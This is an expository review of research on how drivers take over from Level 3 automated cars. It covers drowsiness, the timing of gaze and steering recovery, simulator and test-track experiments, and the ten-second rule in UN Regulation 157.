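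Effects of drowsiness on steering can appear when the simulated car responds to the driver. In *Drowsiness in Conditional Automation* (2016), Gonçalves, Happee and Bengler triggered takeover requests according to how sleepy drivers said they were. Weinbeer and colleagues report that drowsiness in this study had no effect on intervention time, braking or minimum time to collision, but significantly affected sideways acceleration.

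The effect also depends on how drowsy the driver is. In another simulator experiment, moderately drowsy drivers reacted quickly but took over less well, whereas highly drowsy drivers reacted significantly more slowly and kept a smaller safety margin. If a study puts both kinds of driver in one group, the average takeover time may hardly change.

Some experiments may find no effect because few of their drivers are tired when the request comes. Feldhütter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving*, compared people in a monotonous 60-minute simulator drive with people who could choose activities to stay alert. A quarter of the monotonous group showed strong signs of fatigue at some point or fell asleep, mostly after 20 to 40 minutes. Yet at the end of the hour, the group as a whole took over no worse than the other group. Most of its members had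 never been strongly fatigued, and the rest may have recovered by then. Weinbeer and colleagues therefore advise researchers to time the request by the driver's drowsiness instead of the length of the drive.

A dull task can nevertheless make takeovers worse. In a simulator experiment with 73 people, half played a stimulating quiz during a 50-minute automated drive and the others did a monotonous monitoring task. The monitoring group took over less well. Zeeb and colleagues did not find this benefit of a stimulating task in their much shorter drives, and such tasks can also distract the driver. Because everyone in the experiment with the quiz had a task, it can't show whether playing a quiz is safer than watching the road.

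### Detecting drowsiness before the request

A car can detect drowsiness in a manual driver from the way they steer, but not while the car is driving itself, as *Detecting sleep in drivers during highly automated driving* explains. The car then has to observe the driver directly, usually with a camera pointed at the eyes. UN rules already require Level 3 cars to check that the driver is available, but a driver can be in the seat with their eyes open and still be about to fall asleep.

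The ratings by Weinbeer and colleagues indicate roughly how much notice a camera could provide. They were able to rate 30 drivers, and the table shows how many of these had reached each level.

| Time since the start | Drowsy (eyes closed for 1–2 s) | Extremely drowsy (eyes closed for 4 s or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 47% | 17% |
| 45 minutes | 60% | 40% |
| 60 minutes | 73% | 57% |

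Drivers first became drowsy after 30 minutes on average and extremely drowsy after 42. A camera that recognises eye closures of one to two seconds might therefore provide around ten minutes' warning that a typical driver is falling asleep. This estimate is rough because some drivers became drowsy but never extremely drowsy. Drivers also differed widely. One was drowsy within five minutes, and in preliminary tests some people moved up a drowsiness level in less than a minute.

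With ten minutes' warning, the car could offer the driver a game, suggest a break or hand back control while the driver is still fit to drive. If the car detects fatigue only when the driver has to take over, it is too late, because a driver woken from N2 or N3 sleep may need a minute or more and a car approaching an obstacle may have only a few seconds.

Even a good camera system will misclassify some drivers. Weinbeer's observers had to exclude one participant whose eyes were always narrowed, a trait that could also cause errors in software that measures eyelids. Looking down at a phone lowers the eyelids too. A camera can't measure brain waves, so it can't directly distinguish rest, light sleep and deep sleep in a driver whose eyes are closed. It can record how long the eyes have been closed, but Tomzig and colleagues' results suggest that the length of a nap is a poor guide to how badly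 the driver will perform afterwards.

A loud takeover request gets a fast response from a drowsy driver, but it may startle them into swerving. Weinbeer and colleagues suggest adapting the request to the driver's drowsiness or rousing the driver beforehand.

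## How long until drivers drive normally again: the German insurers' study

Drivers can respond quickly and still drive badly, whether they are drowsy or wide awake. Someone who has just switched off the automation may not yet know what is behind the car or how fast it is going. UDV commissioned an experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig that separately timed how long drivers took to switch off the automation and how long they took to learn these things. *Übergabe von hochautomatisiertem Fahren zu manueller Steuerung* ("Handover from highly automated driving to manual control"; Vogelpohl, Vollrath and colleagues, 2016) gives the full results, and *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* (Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath) summarises them in English.

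### Five takeovers and a game of Tetris

Sixty people aged 20 to 76 travelled along a motorway at 120 km/h in a fixed-base simulator. One group drove manually. In the other three groups, the car drove itself while the driver watched the road, read newspaper articles on a tablet or played Tetris on it. The researchers chose Tetris because they wanted a game that was easy to learn and hard to put down. The manual drivers heard a warning at the same points as the other groups, unlike the manual drivers in the 2013 BMW experiment.

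Each person took five drives of about five minutes, each with a different situation. In the easiest, nothing dangerous happened. In three others, the vehicle ahead began to brake 5.25 seconds after the request, once in heavy rain. In the hardest, a crashed car partly blocked the lane at roadworks, 175 m ahead when the request came.

Until the driver operated a lever or touched the brake, the automation stayed in its lane, kept its distance and braked if necessary. If the driver had not taken over after ten seconds, it stopped the car. The researchers didn't tell the drivers about this, because some might have left the car to stop by itself.

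### From the first glance to the speedometer

| Mean time from the request | Watching the road | Reading | Playing Tetris | Driving manually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.12 s | 1.14 s | 1.90 s | Already looking |
| Hand on the wheel | 1.62 s | 3.28 s | 3.90 s | – |
| Foot at the pedals | 2.20 s | 3.86 s | 4.41 s | – |
| Automation switched off | 2.42 s | 4.60 s | 5.14 s | – |
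| First look in the side mirror | 5.57 s | 7.01 s | 7.80 s | 4.94 s |
| First look at the speedometer | 6.21 s | 9.33 s | 10.42 s | 6.71 s |

Many Tetris players struggled to look away from the game. After 1.5 seconds, about 80 percent of the readers had looked at the road, but only half of the Tetris players had. The Tetris players partly caught up when reaching for the wheel, and from that step on the two groups no longer differed significantly.

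After 3 to 4 seconds, 90 percent of the Tetris players had looked at the road. After 6 to 7 seconds, 90 percent had their hands on the wheel and their feet at the pedals, and after 7 to 8 seconds they had switched off the automation. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent to check the mirror and the speedometer.

These takeover times are one to three seconds longer than in several earlier experiments, probably because the drivers were holding a tablet and had little reason to hurry. The Tetris players took longest in the easiest situation, averaging 5.46 seconds.

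### In control, but unable to judge a lane change

The vehicle ahead began to brake 5.25 seconds after the request. By then, about 60 percent of the manual drivers had checked the side mirror, compared with only about 25 percent of the readers and Tetris players. Roughly half of the Tetris players must have switched off the automation by that point, since their mean time for doing so was 5.14 seconds, so at least a quarter of the Tetris players were driving without having looked in the mirror.

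By the usual measure, these drivers had taken over. Suppose one of them switches off the automation after 8 seconds and first looks in the mirror after 15, at the slow end of both ranges. A car in the next lane is travelling at 160 km/h, 40 km/h faster, so it gains 11 m every second. If it is 78 m behind when the driver switches off the automation, it will be alongside when the driver first looks in the mirror. Changing lanes at any point in those seven seconds would risk a collision.

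A single look in the mirror may not be enough to judge a lane change. It shows where the other car is, but the driver has to watch for a moment, or look again, to see how fast it is approaching. Judging a lane change therefore takes at least as long as the time to the first mirror check.

### What a late glance means

But drivers may also look late because they don't need the information yet. At the roadworks, where they had to get past the crashed car, they first checked the mirror after 4.47 seconds on average and the speedometer after 12.87. In the rain, where they mainly had to slow down, they first checked the speedometer after 6.91 seconds and the mirror after 9.31. So the brain doesn't need a fixed 12 to 15 seconds to take in a traffic situation.

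Drivers who had not checked the mirror before the critical event caught up quickly, checking it about three to four seconds afterwards, whether they had been playing, reading or watching the road. Automation seems to disrupt the habit of checking before there is a reason to, and drivers who wait until something happens will have to check when they have the least time.

Automation accounts for only part of the delay. Manual drivers also took almost five seconds to look in the mirror, on average 2.9 seconds less than the Tetris players. For the slower drivers, Vogelpohl and colleagues put the difference at up to five seconds. But the manual drivers may have known more than this comparison suggests, because the study counted only what they looked at after the warning. Someone who had checked the mirror a second earlier would have had little reason to look again.

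### Normal braking, with some help from the car

The drivers' handling of the car looked normal. The groups braked 1.6 to 1.9 seconds after the vehicle ahead did, with no significant difference between them, and kept similar distances. Three readers, two Tetris players and two manual drivers crashed, all at the roadworks, but nobody in the group that had been watching the road did. With about 15 people in each group, these numbers are too small to rank the tasks.

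The automation may have prevented some crashes by braking before the driver took over. In the three situations with a braking vehicle ahead, it did so in about a third of the drives with a tablet, but in only 2 percent of those in which the driver was watching the road. At the roadworks, it began slowing from 120 to 60 km/h as soon as it issued the takeover request. Manual drivers had to do all their own braking, so the similar crash figures don't show how well drivers would have coped if the automation had switched off at once.

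Drivers can also brake behind another vehicle without knowing anything about the next lane. Vogelpohl and colleagues acknowledge that drivers might have done worse in situations that left them more choices.

### Why awareness and steering recover at different speeds

Drivers rebuild situation awareness piece by piece. They take in the road ahead first, which gives them some idea of the danger. In the Braunschweig experiment, drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner in the rain and at the roadworks than in the other situations, so they had probably recognised the difficulty before they moved. They take in the traffic behind, the car's speed and the next lane later, because they have to look for each separately.

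The takeover request can also prompt drivers to act too soon. They can take control with one movement of a lever, even if they haven't seen the surrounding traffic.

Steering is a separate problem because people steer by feel, constantly correcting the wheel according to how the car has just responded, and they get no such feedback while the automation steers. Based on geometry alone, the same wheel angle also produces four times the sideways acceleration at 120 km/h as at 60 km/h, although tyres and suspension reduce the difference in a real car. A driver who last steered in slow traffic and takes over at a higher speed may therefore turn the wheel too far at first and then have to correct it.

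### How long until the steering settles?

Merat, Jamson and colleagues at the University of Leeds followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off (*Transition to manual: Driver behaviour when resuming control from a highly automated vehicle*, 2014). They analysed 37 people driving on a motorway with gentle bends in a moving-base simulator. The automation switched off after six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds.

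For the first ten seconds, the drivers made few steering corrections and the car hardly weaved. Corrections and weaving then increased sharply and settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds, by which time the car had travelled more than a kilometre. The start was probably calm because the automation had left the car in the middle of its lane on a nearly straight road, where small errors took a while to build up, and not because the drivers were steering well. An experimenter who stopped measuring after ten seconds would have missed the worst of the weaving.

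When the automation switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. It was steadier when the automation switched off after the fixed six minutes. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers do better when they expect the handover. But the two drives also differed in where people were looking when the handover came, so the experiment can't show whether expectation or attention made the difference. It also didn't compare these drivers with people who had driven manually throughout, so they may not have been driving normally even when the measurements stopped changing at 40 seconds.

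Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, report a much shorter time. In two simulator experiments, steering and speed settled within eight to ten seconds. Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating when a person is aroused, took longer to settle. Heart rate was still falling after eight seconds in one experiment, and skin conductance was still falling at the end of the measurements in both.

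The difference from the Leeds result may come partly from the method. Gruden and colleagues compared two-second periods and looked for the point at which the changes were no longer significant. The last period began at 12 seconds, so they could not have seen a change at 35 seconds. They also measured how much the steering wheel moved, while the Leeds team measured rapid corrections and the car's position in its lane.

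### Five seconds' notice or fifty

More notice should help drivers rebuild their awareness before they take control. Pampel, Large and colleagues tested this in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, with 16 drivers and no hazard, at the University of Nottingham. A simulated car drove itself through a motorway traffic jam at 40 mph (64 km/h). It announced the handover either 5 or 50 seconds in advance, and the drivers could not take over any earlier. The jam cleared just before the handover. Each driver did both versions twice, once after playing Tetris and once without a task.

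Drivers given 50 seconds sped up sooner. They averaged 103 km/h over the first minute, compared with 98 km/h for those given five seconds, though the gap had almost closed by the end of the minute. Pampel and colleagues take the earlier speeding up as a sign of better situation awareness. This is plausible, since these drivers had more time to see that the road was clearing, but driving faster is not in itself safer. The eye tracker showed no significant difference in how widely the two groups searched the road.

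Unexpectedly, people who had played Tetris showed no clear period of unsteady lane keeping, while people without a task weaved more at first. With five seconds' notice, those without a task took up to 25 seconds to settle. Tetris may have kept the players alert, as some researchers suggest other tasks do. Or people with free hands may have already been turning the wheel when control passed to them, because they were trying to end the automation early. In Zeeb and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, drivers steered worse after reading or watching a video.

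| Experiment | What settled | Time after the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Gruden and colleagues | Steering-wheel movement and speed | 8–10 s |
| Pampel and colleagues, five seconds' notice, no game | Position in the lane | Up to 25 s |
| Merat and colleagues | Steering corrections and position in the lane | 35–40 s |

These experiments suggest that drivers often need longer to steer steadily than to reach the wheel, even with nothing to avoid, but they don't support a single stabilisation time. All the experiments used simulators, though researchers have since tracked how drivers' gaze recovers on public roads.

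### What a time budget has to cover

Kuehn and colleagues recommend a time budget of more than eight seconds so that at least 90 percent of drivers react correctly. At 120 km/h, a car covers 267 m in eight seconds. But it took roughly that long for 90 percent of the Tetris players to switch off the automation, so the slowest of them would have had almost no time left to brake or change lanes.

Vogelpohl and colleagues therefore consider 12 to 15 seconds, or 400 to 500 m at 120 km/h, sufficient for most drivers after a demanding task on a handheld device. Some drivers would need less time if they had no device to put down. But some would need more, since drivers sometimes failed to respond within ten seconds and the automation had to stop the car. The automated drives were also short, and tired drivers might take longer.

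How much time a driver needs depends on what they have to do. If slowing down in the same lane is a safe response, a shorter time budget is easier to justify, because the distracted drivers braked about as promptly as those driving manually. If the driver has to change lanes, the budget must also include time to check the mirror, judge the speed of approaching traffic and wait for a gap. A car can often give that much notice of a motorway exit, but if its sensors detect a crashed vehicle 200 m ahead, it has to start braking itself.

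Giving drivers more notice is also unlikely to solve the steering problem, because although they can look around while the car is steering, they can't practise steering until they have control. Even with 50 seconds' notice, the Nottingham drivers without a task weaved more in their first five seconds of control than in the next five.

Vogelpohl and colleagues recommend that emergency braking and lane-departure and lane-change warnings stay active after the driver takes over. A lane-change warning would be particularly useful to a driver who has taken control but not yet looked in the mirror. Their experiment did not test how many collisions such a warning would prevent.

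## Real cars: test-track and road experiments

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulators, partly because researchers may not expose distracted drivers to the risk of a real crash. In their commentary *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) doubt that an ethics board would allow the 2013 BMW experiment in a real vehicle without extreme precautions, such as using a balloon as the obstacle. Researchers at Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg have run experiments of this kind on a test track.

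### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees in a car that steered and kept its distance almost flawlessly. The test car followed a robot-controlled car along a rural test track at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, and the driver had about three seconds to avoid it. The obstacle had been briefly visible in a curve 14 seconds before the test car reached it.

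This was supervised driving, as at Level 2 rather than Level 3. The car issued no takeover request, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to one.

In the first of three experiments, the researchers simply told 30 drivers to supervise the car. Eleven of them looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, because in this experiment the car braked by itself.

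In the other two experiments the car did not brake for the obstacle. Victor and colleagues gave drivers better instructions, and reminders when they looked away, to try to keep them engaged. One group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | 7 of 30 |
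| Classroom training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |

In total, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but the groups did not differ significantly in crashes. The classroom training had even included a video about obstacles that the car would not detect.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, many assumed it would brake or steer around the obstacle. Of the 16 people who crashed after the classroom training, 11 said they had realised too late that they had to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. But the drivers gave these ratings afterwards, and those who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't braked.

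The clearest evidence comes from the second experiment, in which all five drivers who hit the rubbish bag looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. In the third experiment, looking away may have contributed, since 38 percent of the drivers who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who avoided the obstacle. The two explanations are compatible, because a driver who expects the car to deal with an obstacle has less reason to watch it.

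An earlier failure did not make drivers cautious enough either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 still hit the bag.

The 28 percent figure does not show how often drivers would crash on a real road. The track had no other traffic, and test leaders sat in the car. Some drivers said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag had chosen not to intervene. But these drivers had only half an hour to build trust in the car, while an owner may have months.

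### The same obstacle with a takeover request

*It’s about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) tested what happens when the car signals the driver to take over before the inflatable car comes into view. The study used a Wizard-of-Oz car on the test track, again with Volvo employees and after 30 minutes of driving.

Of the 48 drivers, 33 used the automation and could read, write or use a phone or tablet. Sixteen of them received a takeover request 18 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and the other 17 received it nine seconds before. The obstacle came into view about three seconds before the car would hit it, so drivers had roughly 15 or six seconds to get ready before they could see it. The remaining 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and distance but leaves steering to the driver.

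None of the 33 drives ended in a crash, whereas eight of the 30 trained drivers who met the inflatable car in the experiment by Victor and colleagues hit it. People who were free to look away thus did better than people who had to watch the road. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the request made it clear to drivers that they now had to deal with whatever came next. The drivers who supervised the car had received no such signal. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

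These are the estimated mean times for the drivers who used the automation.

| Time from the takeover request | Nine-second budget | 18-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road ahead | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Start of the last, unbroken look ahead | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

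Only the last row shows a clear difference between the groups. Doubling the time budget hardly changed how soon drivers got ready, but those with 18 seconds kept glancing away for longer, presumably because nothing was happening yet. Drivers took longer to switch off the automation than drivers in most simulator experiments took to start steering or braking. To switch it off, they had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds, and a bar on the display showed that they had six seconds to do it.

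The extra time made the manoeuvre gentler. The mean peak sideways acceleration was 1.5 m/s² for drivers given 18 seconds, 2.5 m/s² for those given nine and 2.1 m/s² for those using cruise control. The paper's abstract and results section differ on which group tended to brake before the obstacle appeared, but in the speed records, the 18-second group slowed slightly on average and the other two did not.

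Even the nine-second group came close to the drivers with cruise control. In the BMW simulator, by contrast, peak accelerations after automation were two to three times as high as in manual driving. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) is named for such harsher manoeuvres and for the delayed responses that simulator experiments have found after automation.

The track and simulator experiments differed in timing and speed, so comparing them doesn't show that the simulator exaggerated these effects. The BMW drivers heard the request at the moment the crash site appeared, so they had to put down the tablet, find the wheel and choose a way out all at once. The drivers on the track could do the first two before there was anything to avoid, and they were travelling at 70 km/h instead of 120. The results suggest that much of the harm comes from having to get ready and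 respond to the hazard at the same time, which could be equally true in a simulator.

Three drivers in the 18-second group were much slower than the rest. Two failed to switch off the automation on the first try because they missed the buttons or let go too soon. The third was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat. Given nine seconds instead of 18, they would have had little time left to deal with the obstacle.

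The researchers could make the request this early only because they knew where the obstacle was. A real car's cameras could not normally see it behind the vehicle ahead. De Winter and colleagues argue that time budgets of 20 seconds or more are realistic for roadworks and motorway exits, which the car can find on a map. They also ask why a car whose sensors do recognise an obstacle far ahead should hand over control at all, instead of braking or steering by itself.

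### Eyes on the display

Other experiments recorded how drivers respond to takeover requests on public roads. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people four requests each, after five or six minutes of automated driving. Everyone switched off the automation within ten seconds.

The drivers looked up, put their hands on the wheel, moved their feet to the pedals and switched off the automation in different orders and at different times. This sequence depended more on where they were looking when the request came than on how many requests they had already had. On German motorways, Naujoks and colleagues (2019) found that the movements needed to put a task aside also matter.

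In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) examined where drivers looked, apparently during the same drives. The 30 Volvo employees travelled around Gothenburg in a Wizard-of-Oz car on roads with limits of 70 or 80 km/h. The paper compares the system to Level 4, but the drivers had to take over when asked, as they would at Level 3, and had six seconds to do so. The researchers classified each driver's gaze direction ten times a second, from 30 seconds before each request to 30 seconds after it.

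| Period | Gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Manual driving | 71–75% |
| Last 30 seconds of automated driving | 41% |
| One second after the request | 8% |
| First six seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |

The takeover request initially drew drivers' eyes away from the road. When it came, 37 percent were looking ahead, and a second later only 8 percent were. Most of the others were looking at the instrument cluster, where a message announced the end of automated driving and a shrinking red bar showed how much time remained. In three quarters of the takeovers, drivers looked at the cluster at least twice within six seconds.

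The drivers' attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving. At 80 km/h, a car covers 333 m in that time. All the drivers had switched off the automation within ten seconds, so they spent at least five seconds driving manually while still looking ahead less than usual. Measuring only their first look at the road would not have shown this, because many drivers looked up and then down again.

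Drivers were not necessarily inattentive for those 15 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues counted only looking at the road ahead, so a driver who checked the mirrors after taking over lowered the score, even though checking them is useful. The 15 seconds also describes the group as a whole, so some drivers probably recovered sooner. The researchers chose the boundary by looking at the graph.

The delay may also depend on the display. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest projecting the message onto the windscreen so that drivers don't have to look down, but caution that they may then read the message without taking in the road behind it. A spoken request might avoid this problem, but wasn't part of this experiment.

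### Are drivers faster in real cars?

Eriksson and colleagues made the most direct comparison between simulator and road. They compared takeovers in the Southampton simulator with takeovers by other drivers on public roads in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Both groups only watched the automation, and nothing dangerous happened.

In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) report that drivers on the road responded faster than those in the simulator. One likely reason is that a mistake on a real road has consequences. The controls may also have contributed, because drivers in the simulator had to reach for a button on a central screen, while a Tesla driver can end Autopilot by turning the wheel or pressing the brake.

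Eriksson and colleagues also found that the distributions of times in the two settings were strongly correlated, and concluded that the simulator is a valid tool for studying such takeovers. The correlation supports using simulators to study how takeover times are spread among drivers. It doesn't mean that the times are the same, because two distributions can correlate perfectly even if every takeover in one takes a second longer. Since different people took part in each setting, the comparison can't show whether someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

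In some ways, drivers in the Swedish experiments were slower and less attentive than drivers in simulators. On the test track, they took about three seconds to look at the road ahead, compared with two seconds or less in several simulator experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues cite. In real traffic, drivers using automation looked at the road 41 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent in a simulator experiment by Jamson and colleagues (2013). The Gothenburg drivers may have felt unusually safe because they could see the person in the back seat, whom the researchers had introduced as a safety driver.

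Engineers therefore can't use a single conversion factor to turn simulator times into road times. A simulator can probably show that a handheld phone delays the driver more than a mounted one, but engineers need a real car, with its own display and controls, to measure the difference in seconds.

### What practice changes

Owners will take over many times, so first attempts may underestimate how well they will do. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that drivers took over faster as they completed more rides in two experiments with Wizard-of-Oz cars on real roads, by Rydström and colleagues (2023) and Dillmann and colleagues (2023). This agrees with the simulator experiments, in which the second takeover was about a second faster than the first.

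Drivers who take over faster with practice don't necessarily take over better. In the Gothenburg experiment, drivers looked at the road for about 35 to 37 percent of the first six seconds after each of the four requests, and this did not improve. If practice teaches people to find the buttons sooner but not to look up sooner, they will understand even less of the traffic around them when they take control. But four requests in an hour may be too few to show a change. Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers might eventually learn what the tone means and stop reading the display.

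Practice also builds trust. In a simulator experiment by Metz and colleagues (2021), cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, people came to trust the automation more and watch the road less over six sessions on different days. *Do you trust me?*, a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, examined how drivers respond when the car itself swerves to avoid a sudden hazard. After a couple of hours on public roads, most did not intervene. The researchers infer that these drivers trusted the car, but they did not ask the drivers about trust.

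It was reasonable for drivers in that experiment to let the car swerve, because it was dealing with the hazard. The drivers who hit the obstacle in Victor and colleagues' experiment made the same assumption about a car that was not dealing with it. Someone who has seen an automated car handle many situations correctly has little basis for recognising one that it will not handle.

### The short times of test drivers

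Manufacturers' reports on their own road tests contain some of the shortest takeover times. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues.

That average must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers, because a simple average of four means that include 0.83 and 3.10 can't be below 1.40. It therefore mostly reflects the manufacturers with the fastest drivers.

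Liang and colleagues present the gap as a sign that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the drivers differ at least as much as the setting. Companies testing automated cars employ safety drivers, who are trained for the job and are supposed to stay alert and watch the road. They have no other task, such as writing email or using a tablet, to put aside before taking over. Their job resembles that of a Level 2 driver, whatever level of automation the company is developing.

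Safety drivers also often switch off the automation before the car does. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements of test vehicles, which found that people initiated three quarters of them. A safety driver who takes over because a situation looks risky has already understood it, whereas someone reading in a Level 3 car has to start assessing it when the request sounds.

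The manufacturers' figures are thus a rough guide to how fast a prepared person can respond, but they are far too optimistic for ordinary owners. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 53 m further in 2.72 seconds than in 1.14 seconds.

### Driving assessors who kept watching

Bazilinskyy and colleagues recruited eight assessors from the Dutch driving test authority, who train future examiners, and drove them through real traffic jams in an automated car in November 2024.

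The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, at a dummy steering wheel and in front of a screen with a live view of the road, while a professional drove. Unlike the participants in most such experiments, they knew beforehand that it was a Wizard-of-Oz car. The researchers told them they could take their eyes off the road while the simulated system was active and only had to be ready to take over when asked. The researchers also asked the assessors to think aloud.

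Over an average of 73 minutes, the assessors kept almost all their attention on the traffic. They checked the mirrors, looked for escape routes and tried to predict what the system would do. One briefly looked at a phone. Together they received 88 takeover requests, and took over another 43 times without being asked, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up other traffic. When a request came for no visible reason, they were puzzled and searched for the cause.

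Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the assessors treated a Level 3 system much like a Level 2 system. The experiment encouraged this, because the assessors had to watch the road to comment on the drive, and frequent takeover requests gave them little chance to relax. One assessor attributed the constant vigilance to professional habit, and another expected ordinary drivers to check their mirrors less.

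The behaviour of drivers in Gothenburg supports that expectation. They also travelled on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, but one of them looked away for about five minutes, almost a whole stretch of automated driving.

The experiment showed that not everyone looks away from the road when allowed to, and it collected reasons that a questionnaire might have missed, but eight people are too few to show how common such behaviour is. Even if the eight had been a random sample of Dutch assessors and had all watched the road, up to about 31 percent of assessors might still behave differently. We can learn almost nothing about drivers in general from this sample. The experiment also didn't measure takeover times or steering, and the assessors' dummy controls could not have revealed a badly executed lane change.

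Bazilinskyy and colleagues wanted to help examiners decide what to expect of a learner in a Level 3 car. They propose that candidates should check all around the car before they steer or brake, look for the reason for the takeover request and confirm that the automation is off. But a Dutch driving test lasts only about half an hour, so an examiner could not see whether a candidate who does all this at the first request would still do it after months of uneventful automated driving.

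## Ten seconds in law: UN Regulation 157 and the first Level 3 cars

The takeover requests in the study of Dutch assessors in traffic jams were based on *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the first international rules for approving Level 3 cars. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which control the car's steering and speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, mostly motorways. It took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

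The ten seconds that Level 3 drivers have to take over come from UN Regulation 157. After issuing a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. But the regulation does not guarantee that the car will be at least ten seconds away from an obstacle when it issues the request.

### From the request to the stop

The car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, whenever it can't continue driving itself. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough that it could stop in time if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must also do so immediately if a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

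| Time since the request | What the car must or may do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a picture of hands on a steering wheel, sound a tone or vibrate, and suspend whatever the driver is doing on the built-in screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Intensify the warning and add a vibration or jolt, unless the car is standing still |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin the minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

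The car keeps driving in the meantime. It is allowed to slow down, but not to stop unless the situation requires it. The stronger warning after four seconds gives a second chance to someone who missed the tone, like the 79-year-old driver in Körber and colleagues' experiment.

In the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can take over while it slows down. Once the car has stopped, the automation switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the car. The driver doesn't always get ten seconds, because the manoeuvre may begin at once if the car or its automation has a severe failure.

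Drivers can take over by steering, braking or accelerating with their hands on the wheel. After the car asks them to take over, holding the wheel is enough if the car confirms that they are attentive. To confirm this, it only has to detect that they are looking mainly at the road, looking at a mirror or facing the road. The late mirror checks in the Braunschweig experiment suggest that a driver can pass this test without knowing whether the next lane is free.

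After the driver takes over, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking must stay active, as Vogelpohl and colleagues recommended. But the car may not switch automatically to continuous Level 2 steering or speed control. This makes sense, because a driver who felt the car still steering might not realise they were now responsible for it.

### How far a car travels in ten seconds

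Before a planned event, the car needs enough room to keep its speed for ten seconds and then stop. It covers 167 m in those ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 201 m in total at 60 km/h and 524 m at 130 km/h. Time budgets are usually calculated at constant speed, so these totals correspond to 12.1 and 14.5 seconds.

For planned events, the regulation therefore gives drivers roughly the 12 to 15 seconds that Vogelpohl and colleagues considered enough for most distracted drivers. The car can give this much warning because a map shows where the motorway ends.

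The car may detect an unplanned event well under ten seconds before reaching it, because the minimum distance at which the regulation requires its sensors to recognise something ahead is far shorter than the distance it covers in ten seconds.

| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Minimum sensor range | Time to cover that range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 46 m | 2.8 s | 28 m |
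| 100 km/h | 278 m | 90 m | 3.2 s | 77 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 150 m | 4.2 s | 130 m |

Manufacturers can install better sensors, but at 130 km/h a car with only the minimum detection range would reach an obstacle 4.2 seconds after detecting it. Many drivers would not have put down their phones by then. The range is long enough, however, for the car to stop by itself. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 m, which leaves about 20 m of the range, or half a second, for the car to react.

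### When there is no time to ask

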